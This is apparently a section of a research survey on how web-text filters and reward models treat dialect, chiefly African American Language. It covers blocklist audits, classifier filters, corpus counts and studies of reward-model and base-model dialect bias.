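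A large part of the English web consists of organizations presenting themselves to customers, members or donors. This affects what would count as normal under a reward mined from it. Suppose the prompt is a sentence about a new phone. On a product page, the next sentence will probably praise the battery. In a forum, somebody may reply that the battery is terrible and that the first writer should have read the earlier thread. A news report would give the price and quote an analyst, and a tutorial would explain how to replace the battery.

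Each of these is a good continuation by the standards of its genre. A continuation reward learns to identify the genre and score the text by those standards. If the prompt gives few clues about genre, a likelihood reward will tend to favor the most common one, so a developer who wanted frank advice could get advertising copy. Vote rewards draw on a narrower range of text, because product pages and news reports have no competing replies to vote on. They come from forums and reflect the standards of people who like answering questions.

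Genre also limits dialect. Most organizations write their public pages in the standard variety, and many pay someone to enforce it. Comment sections and personal blogs have more room for other varieties, so any change in the mix of genres also changes the mix of dialects, even if nobody intended it.

### Text that machines wrote

Some of the newest web text has no human author. The marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of those published from late 2024 onwards as mainly machine-written. The share rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off. The sample covered only articles and similar pages, so the estimate does not apply to the web as a whole.

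In smaller languages, machine translation is an older source of artificial text. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that 57% of the 6.4 billion sentences they collected had translations in at least two other languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests that machines had produced them. Much of this material was simple, low-quality content, probably written to attract advertising. For a language with little other text online, a likelihood reward could end up measuring how closely text resembles translated English listicles.

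People also use models to write under their own names. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of the text in corporate press releases. The share in complaints was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had a college education. Web corpora already contain little writing from people in these areas, and models now write some of it.

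Programmers adopted these tools even faster. The share of respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The site has banned machine-written answers since December 2022, but moderators cannot catch them all.

Help from a chatbot can also change whose norms a text follows. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts about their own culture, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans' in style and in what it described, while the Americans' writing changed less. If such text goes online, a crawler will record it as Indian English.

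A reward mined from recent pages may even indirectly reflect annotators' preferences, because some of the text comes from chatbots that other companies trained on annotators' choices.

Removing machine-written text is risky as well. Another team led by Liang (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they misclassified 61% of the essays as machine-written. The detectors made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may be better, but a developer who used one without checking it could remove the work of many second-language writers from the corpus.

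### Pages without authors

Most web pages contain no reliable information about who wrote them. Lucy and colleagues could study authors only because some sites include descriptions of themselves, and even that information was patchy. They found a country for 63% of the sites, whereas country codes in web addresses, such as ".uk", would have placed only about 10%. In a hand check of 200 pages, the country a page mentioned most often was the owner's about 79% of the time. They did not try to record race or gender, because few pages include either and guesses could easily be wrong.

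Sites with an "about" page are also unusual. A forum reply has a username at most, a product description names a company, and a comment copied to another site may have no information about who wrote it. The text slices that Fan and colleagues used for their continuation rewards don't include even these details.

Researchers can instead infer a writer's race from their neighborhood, as Blodgett and colleagues did, or from the language itself. The second method can estimate how much African American Language (AAL) a corpus contains, but it is a poor guide to how many of the writers are Black. A Black lawyer's page in White Mainstream English would count as mainstream text, and a British student's joke in borrowed AAL spellings would count as AAL.

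## Which writing the filters keep and remove

Common Crawl saves spam, menus, error messages and pornography, so developers filter its pages before training a model on them. A filter can remove one group's writing more often than another's without any record of who wrote each page, for example because that group uses a banned word. Researchers have measured this in filters and corpora, not in reward models. It matters for mined rewards because a reward can learn only from pages that the filters kept, and its base model learned from filtered pages too.

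### How a page gets through

Most developers filter by language first. A small program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer drops pages that score below a cut-off. The cut-off was 0.99 for Google's C4 corpus. For FineWeb, a newer corpus from Hugging Face, it is 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb.

A word blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. C4 used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

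Rule-based filters check a page's form. C4's rules drop lines with fewer than three words or no final punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model limit length, repetition and symbols, and require some common words such as "the", "of" and "with".

To build a classifier filter, a developer picks sources that seem good and trains a program to tell them from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI picked Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For DCLM, a 2024 corpus, the developers picked answers from ELI5, a subreddit where people explain things simply, and OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers that came mostly from GPT-4. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reused both and added textbook-style writing by language models.

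The last kind of filter takes its score from a language model. In the older version, a small model trained on Wikipedia measures how predictable each page is, and the developer drops the least predictable ones. This score is effectively a likelihood reward. In the newer version, which produced FineMath, a small classifier learns to reproduce a chat model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Pages that score at least 3 contain 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

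Developers rarely run a large model on every page because it takes too much computation. Small classifiers also differ a good deal in how much computation they need. *MiniCPM4* estimates that the kind used for FineWeb-Edu needs about 6,000 hours on graphics processors to score 15 trillion tokens. fastText, the simpler word-based kind used for DCLM, needs less than 1,000 hours on an ordinary server.

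### What a word list removes

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the first detailed audit of a blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, for which they rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The study is now old, but few later audits have examined the removed pages so closely.

The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

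Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand check, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

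Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had fitted to tweets, and labeled the page with its most probable variety. The list removed 42% of the pages labeled AAL, 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labeled WME. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

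A later count in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar result. C4 had 447,032 AAL pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. But AAL was very rare even without the blocklist, at 0.11% of the corpus, compared with 0.07% with it.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including the same word list, on sentences from a 2024 crawl that mention a gender or a place of origin. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men.

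The analysis covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages measure how often the word list was among the filters responsible, not how often an ordinary sentence about a transgender person gets flagged. The pattern also depends on the filter, since a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, a rate so high that many of those sentences may come from one kind of page, such as adult advertising.

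Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the true error rate is probably lower. In one clear error, the toxicity classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Dolma corpus flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape the skin to examine a wart.

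These problems extend beyond a single list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the harm filters those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups that face discrimination appear less often in the data.

### English that fails the language check

Lucy and colleagues tested filters by website owners' place and occupation. They scored a random page from each site with ten filters and compared the results with how the owner described themselves on the site's "about" page. Their study dates from January 2024, and several of the filters are older.

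All four language detectors gave their lowest scores to sites from Asia, even after adjustment for topic, page length and whether an organization or an individual ran the site. One detector, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues read some paragraphs the detectors had labeled as non-English. Some were in English but contained many local names of people, places or products. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed two languages or repeated the text in translation.

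The study probably understates the loss, since it started with pages that one of the detectors had already scored above 0.5. It found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audited a current corpus, FineWeb, and its multilingual successor by region and cultural topic. Every combination of region and topic had some text, but some regions had more than 100 times as much as others. Filtering, crawling and unequal access to the web all contribute to this gap, so its size doesn't show how much is due to filtering.

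### A classifier filter as a score of good writing

A classifier filter gives every page a number, and the developer keeps the pages with high numbers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write down what an ideal classifier of this kind would compute. Let H(x) be the probability of page x among the favored texts and W(x) its probability in the web crawl. With equal numbers of training examples from each, the score is

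s(x) = H(x) / (H(x) + W(x)).

Rearranging gives

log [s(x) / (1 − s(x))] = log H(x) − log W(x).

This filter has the same form as the ideal continuation reward, but without a prompt. It treats text from the favored sources as chosen and ordinary web pages as rejected. A developer who mines a reward from a corpus filtered this way has therefore applied one learned score of good writing before training the reward.

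Suppose a grammatical feature of some dialect appears in one favored text in 10,000 and in one web page in 1,000. A page that is otherwise equally typical of both collections scores about 0.50 without the feature and 0.09 with it. The score drops because the favored authors rarely use the dialect, even if nobody thinks the dialect is bad.

The sources the filters favor also reflect other people's judgements. Reddit users' votes decided which linked pages OpenAI treated as good, and GPT-4, which wrote most of OpenHermes, had learned from hired annotators. Some of these judgements can pass through the filter into a likelihood reward.

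### Whose pages score well

The best-known study of a classifier filter is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI had not released the GPT-3 filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. Their version correctly distinguished favored text from ordinary web text 92% of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to census figures for the surrounding area.

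A regression on 968 of the schools estimated how each feature of a school or its area related to its average score, with the other features held constant:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| County 10 percentage points more rural | −0.7 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
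| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between two hypothetical schools. One is a city school in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home is worth $800,000. The other is a quarter of its size, in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and the typical home is worth $100,000.

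Together, these features explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Topic made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. The filter therefore favored long, impersonal articles on subjects that newspapers cover, and wealthier urban schools may simply publish more of these.

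Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. News from reliable and unreliable outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question, with one question about advertising raising the score by 67 points. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than novels and non-fiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. Some of the prose came from the same book collection that supplied the filter's favored examples, which may have raised its scores, but this doesn't explain the result for news.

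Lucy and colleagues showed in tests how much the choice of favored source matters. They simulated one filter that kept only the top tenth of pages and another that removed the bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, every figure below would be about 10%.

| Favored source | Kept most often by the strict filter | Removed most often by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
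| Reddit links | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |

The classifier trained on Wikipedia also removed the pages of 20% of people who called themselves "momma". Pages of people in more prestigious occupations tended to get higher scores, though the relationship was weak. As with the school newspapers, much of the difference came from topic. A home inspector's page, for example, is about home inspection, which Wikipedia covers very little.

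Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organizations can pay for editing. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. These filters therefore do not simply favor professional writing.

### Current classifiers

By 2026, developers had largely stopped using the GPT-3 filter. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still warns that filtering removes minority dialects, but it relies on studies from 2024 and earlier. Newer work has examined style more than dialect.

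Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the most useful recent test in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers that Nvidia made for its Nemotron-CC corpus.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
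|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, first version | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, second version | 1.18 | 1.59 |

With the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting model may have tidied up the content as well, so style may not account for the whole gain. Still, the original and rewritten pages should be much closer in content than pages from different websites.

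Part of the problem comes from the ratings that the classifiers learn to copy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave students the same instructions as the chat model, and the students' scores for 100 pages averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

The experiment did not include dialect, but a researcher could extend it by running the original pages through Mire and colleagues' AAL translation program and counting how many fall below the cut-off.

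### How much African American Language is left

Deas and colleagues searched 12 corpora for AAL with the same tweet model that Dodge and colleagues had used. For four of the largest they searched a sample. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Documents labeled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
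| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a pool of lightly filtered pages that its makers intended others to filter further. Its figure is rough, because the counts printed beside it (684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million) give 0.39%. The older RedPajama corpus used a classifier that favors pages resembling those Wikipedia cites.

FineWeb-Edu is the subset of FineWeb that passed an educational filter. AAL is about thirty times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, so a page labeled AAL was about one thirtieth as likely to pass the filter as the average page.

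How much of this is due to the filter depends on what the label means. Three native speakers of AAL, all trained in linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had labeled and looked for any identifiable feature of AAL.

| Model's probability that the text is AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
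| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The model was wrong more often than right, and it was least accurate when it was most confident. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These words are common in tweets from Black neighborhoods, so a model trained on tweets treats them as evidence of dialect. Other errors were texts in different language varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

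These rates aren't enough to correct the totals, because the annotators checked only texts with a probability of at least 0.5, which make up about 60,000 of C4's 280,604 labeled pages. Nobody checked the rest or counted the AAL texts the model missed, so the true share of AAL in C4 could be lower or higher than 0.07%.

The errors also affect comparisons between corpora. An educational filter should remove lists of search terms, so some of the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu comes from correct removals. Dodge and colleagues' figure of 42% has the same weakness, but other evidence supports their finding that the blocklist removes AAL disproportionately. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to detect 17 grammatical features of AAL, such as habitual "be", and all 17 were less common in C4 after the blocklist was applied. Their annotators also found AAL more often in the labeled texts that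 the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept.

Tweets are another difficulty because they are often informal and rude in any dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a popular set of AAL tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The crowdworkers had instructions to fix punctuation and remove emoticons. Against instructions, they often removed swear words too, and in more than 10% of the pairs the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A filter that removes text only for swearing would therefore look biased against AAL on such data. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing AAL tweets with other people's tweets instead.

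### Who wrote the AAL that remains

The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Of those, 70% did not seem to have a human author. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated slang and companies' social media posts, one of which had the line "Ball out by clicking the link below".

Song lyrics are also common. About 12% of the labeled pages in C4 share a sequence of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they differ from the way people talk to a chatbot.

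The annotators thought 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to write. These figures deserve less weight than the one on native speakers, because the annotators agreed fairly well about who was a native speaker (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all about what was inappropriate (0.19) or stereotyped (−0.02).

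This could distort a continuation reward even if the reward did not penalize AAL in general. If AAL in the corpus is often followed by a chorus or an advertisement, the reward could score one highly as a response to a question in AAL, though no one has tested this.

### Sixteen filters on AAL text

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly by comparing their average scores on 235,490 texts labeled AAL from RedPajama-v2 and the same number labeled WME. The filters included a language detector, a toxicity classifier, a score for how predictable a text is to a model trained on Wikipedia, the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and several that rely on a large language model's ratings.

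Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave African American Language (AAL) texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that favor Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL. Many of the texts labeled as AAL consist of musicians' names, so Wikipedia's many articles about musicians may help explain this.

The result of 13 out of 16 is good evidence that filters remove what the tweet model labels as AAL, but weaker evidence that they penalise the dialect itself. The texts had an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and annotators confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range as AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts labelled AAL in this test were not AAL. The WME texts were also about 50% longer on average, and both Gururangan's and Lucy's teams found that classifier filters tend to favour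 longer pages.

A second test used texts whose origin was better known:

| Genre | Source | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers | 11,787 |
| Song lyrics | Hip hop and rap songs | 10,000 |
| Social media | Tweets labeled AAL | 50,000 |

Eleven of the 16 filters gave their highest average scores to the conversations, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters thus tended to favor the most natural AAL of the three. But such transcripts are rare online, so the filters have few of them to keep. Deas and colleagues conclude that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it. The study had no matching set of WME conversations, lyrics and tweets to test whether the filters score WME conversations higher than AAL ones.

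### Whether good filtering needs these exclusions

The case for filtering is strong because unfiltered crawls contain huge amounts of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech, and models trained on filtered text do better on tests. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus. For most choices of the text the filter was set to favor, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose as the filter became stricter.

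The favored text that worked best was the ARC-Easy test itself. A filter can improve a test score by selecting pages that resemble the test rather than by removing bad writing. Nait Saada and colleagues also checked whether the selected pages had the same effect as cleaner data. Training on clean text should help a model even on messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this effect when they mixed clean and corrupted documents themselves, but not with the classifier's selections. They conclude that what the classifier measures as quality is closer to similarity of style or subject.

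Two popular filters also improve scores on different tests. Ben Allal and colleagues trained one model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and another on the same amount of DCLM. The first did better on tests of school and academic knowledge. The second, whose corpus has more conversational writing, did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense. They ended up using a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, likewise added pages from a filter with a broader idea of quality, because its developers thought FineWeb-Edu leaned towards subjects that popular benchmarks cover.

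None of these benchmarks would show developers that the filter they are tuning removes a dialect. *FineWeb2* (2025) acknowledges that the tests used to design its filters do not measure bias or diversity, and Deas and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL.

The blocklist removed about 166,000 pages labeled AAL from C4. Restoring them all would enlarge the corpus by less than 0.05%, too little to have much effect on general benchmark scores in either direction.

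Developers can keep out pornography without a word list. FineWeb blocks adult sites by their addresses, and models trained on it outperform models trained on C4. Yet FineWeb has a smaller share of AAL-labeled pages than C4, so other steps must also affect which pages are kept. Its rules against repetition may be one of them, since lyrics and lists of search terms are repetitive.

Adding more AAL to the corpus would not necessarily benefit its speakers. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors do not want their writing used at all, and the texts that C4's blocklist removed were more often stereotyped or inappropriate than those it kept. Deas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in WME. A model may need AAL text to understand a question, but it does not have to answer in AAL.

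Abuse is the hardest case. A word list can't distinguish a reclaimed slur between friends from the same word used by a racist, so a filter that removes the second also removes the first. A classifier that uses context could in principle separate them. But the toxicity classifier that Deas and colleagues tested was trained on comments people had rated for toxicity, so it can repeat the raters' mistakes about dialect.

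## How reward models score dialect

Reward models can repeat raters' mistakes about dialect too. Two studies tested 27 reward models between them by comparing the scores the models gave to texts that mean the same thing in different dialects. Those models learned mainly from preference pairs labeled by people or other AI models. Nobody seems to have published such a test of mined rewards, so the evidence about them is indirect.

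### Translated chatbot answers

Mire and colleagues tested 17 public reward models with between 1.7 billion and 19 billion parameters. Twelve have an added scoring layer. The other five are language models trained directly on preference pairs, and they score an answer by how much more probable that training made it. They could identify training data for 13 of the models. Some of the datasets are mixtures that may include forum votes, but none of the models was trained on votes alone.

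The test texts came from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Mire and colleagues removed questions that involved computer code, leaving 1,843, each with a better and a worse answer. Their translation program applied ten rules of AAL grammar and ten rules for spelling words as AAL speakers pronounce them. In earlier work, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the results of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

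When both the prompts and the answers were in AAL, all 17 models picked the better answer less often. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new errors concerned safety. When the question about a partner's iPhone PIN was in WME, one model preferred a refusal, but in AAL it preferred the answer "1234".

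The translation program may have caused part of this drop. For a question asking for 45 divided by 9, the program turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." A reward model then scored the wrong answer, "22.5", higher. Like "1234", that answer contains no words to translate. A model that gives low scores to the translated spelling will make more errors when the better answer is long and the worse one is short, even if it handles the meaning correctly.

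Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 models scored the WME version higher on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. For paired texts, d is usually the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By that definition, if the differences follow a bell curve, the WME version scores higher in about 67% of pairs at d = 0.44 and 85% at d = 1.03.

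The dialect of the question made very little difference to this preference. After a WME question, the advantage of a WME answer averaged 0.62 across the models. After an AAL question it averaged 0.57, and every model still scored the WME answer higher. Training on such a reward would therefore push a chatbot to answer all AAL speakers in WME, which some of them prefer and others don't.

### Human-written pairs

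The results were much less consistent when people had written both versions. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 such pairs, most of them AAL tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in WME. Nine models scored the AAL versions higher, six scored the WME versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The effects ranged from 0.65 in favor of AAL to 0.34 in favor of WME.

The tweets in these pairs were not replies to a question, so the reward models had to score them as answers to an empty prompt, which is not how anyone uses a reward model. Most of the tweets come from the set that Harvey and colleagues criticized for differences in swearing and formality. They point out that the rewrites are also often longer and sometimes change the meaning. One rewrite replaced an insult with a polite "What do you think?" The extra swearing in the AAL tweets should have lowered their scores with models trained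 to avoid offensive answers, which makes the nine preferences for AAL more surprising.

The strong, uniform preference for WME thus appears only with machine-translated text. This preference may reflect how the reward models score AAL in realistic chatbot answers, or it may partly reflect how they score odd spelling. The study did not include a misspelled WME version of each answer, which would have helped separate these explanations.

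### The same answer to a question in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems in WME and AAL. The models had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and included several of the Skywork models that Fan and colleagues used for comparison.

If a reward model judged only meaning, the two versions should get the same score. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores on average. Five favored the WME version and three the AAL version. The direction also depended on the task:

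| Task | WME score minus AAL score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These averages combine models that score on different scales, so models with widely spread scores count for more. The standardized effect for each task was small, at 0.25 or less. For individual models, Yang's test statistics imply effects of at most about 0.42, just below the smallest effect that Mire and colleagues found with translated answers.

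These preferences can reverse between closely related reward models. The Allen Institute for AI trained two such models from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The one built on the base model favored WME questions by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favored AAL questions by 0.19.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the WME texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The average effect was 0.24 for AAL. This is weak evidence of a bias toward AAL, because "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect and informal words may fit an informal question better.

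### How both studies can be right

The results conflict only if a reward model has one fixed attitude to AAL. The tests measured different things:

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, translated answers | The chatbot's answer | All 17 models favored WME |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | A short text with no question | 6 favored WME, 9 favored AAL, 2 neither |
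| Yang, reasoning problems | The user's question | 5 favored WME, 3 favored AAL, 2 neither |
| Yang, single tokens | A one-token answer | Dialect tokens usually scored higher |

A reward model could easily give a low score to a chatbot that writes in African American Language (AAL) and still score a correct answer normally when the user writes in AAL. Reward models may well learn this from annotated preferences, because the chosen answers are nearly all in White Mainstream English, whoever asks. The studies also used different reward models, and Yang's are mostly newer.

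The test of translated answers is the most relevant to training a chatbot, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same question. The gaps Yang found would matter only if asking the question in AAL also changed how the answers ranked. Mire and colleagues found a fall in accuracy that suggests this can happen, but the answers in their test changed dialect too.

### The gap in base models

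Yang's most relevant result for mined rewards comes from base models rather than reward models, but Yang measured the same probabilities that a likelihood reward uses. The nine models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

All nine models had a higher loss on the African American Language (AAL) problems than on the White Mainstream English (WME) ones, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and about 0.56 on average. A gap of 0.56 nats means that a typical WME token is 1.75 (e^0.56) times as probable as a typical AAL token.

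Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long in both dialects, with the same gap of 0.56 nats per token. A likelihood reward that adds up the log-probabilities would favor the WME version by 28 nats (50 × 0.56). The WME version would be more than a trillion times as probable, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would be virtually certain to win. If the reward averages over tokens instead, the WME version's advantage is 0.56 nats and its chance of winning is 64%.

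Averaging doesn't change the best-of-N result in this example, because the WME answer still scores higher and is always chosen. It matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap affects the result. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, the averaged reward would multiply the odds of the WME version by 1.75 if the drift penalty had a weight of 1, and by about 270 if the weight were 0.1.

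The gaps could be larger or smaller for real answers, because Yang measured problems on their own, while a likelihood reward scores an answer given the question before it. A question in AAL should raise the likelihood of an AAL answer, but how much is uncertain.

Averaging the loss over tokens is also flawed, because it can hide part of the penalty that a sum gives to extra tokens if those tokens are easy to predict. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, used about 0.07 more tokens per word for AAL tweets than for their WME rewrites. In an extreme case from Yang's tests with deliberately damaged text, text in aLtErNaTiNg capitals typically had a lower loss per token than the original, presumably because it breaks into many short, predictable tokens. An averaged likelihood reward would then score the alternating capitals higher.

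Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was typically 1.65 times as high for AAL as for WME on the reasoning problems. Deleting 5% of the letters at random from the WME text multiplied perplexity by 1.43, and deleting 15% multiplied it by 2.06. A likelihood reward would therefore score correct AAL much like badly typed WME.

Some of this sensitivity may persist when developers turn a base model into a reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of ten reward models scored more common words higher, and suggests that the scores reflect patterns carried over from the base models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models can favor phrasing that resembles their base model's style. But Yang's reward models did not consistently favor WME, so a base model's loss alone does not predict its reward model's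 dialect preference.

### What models associate with AAL speakers

A model can also infer things about the writer from dialect. Sociolinguists have long studied how people do this by playing them recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They put an AAL or a WME text into a prompt such as "A person who says … is" and compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

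For an adjective t, the score is the average over many texts of

log P(t | prompt with the AAL text) − log P(t | prompt with the WME text).

Each term is the likelihood reward for a one-word answer, so applying the method to a base model comes close to testing how such a reward responds to the user's dialect. A positive score for "lazy" means the reward for that answer is higher when the user uses AAL.

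The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American Language (AAL) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In surveys from 1933 and 1951, American students put the same three words among their top five for African Americans. When asked explicitly about African Americans, the models gave much more favorable adjectives. The contrast was greatest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. The models also matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke AAL.

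Hofmann and colleagues used the same rewritten tweets, so swearing and informality may explain part of the effect. They cannot easily explain all of it, because single features such as habitual "be" also strengthened the stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text also indicated that a general reaction to nonstandard writing did not fully explain the results.

Later studies mostly support the finding, though with smaller or less consistent effects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to rate the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. This matters to developers who use language models to label preference pairs, since the model often sees both answers side by side. Naming the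 dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues got favorable answers when they named a race.

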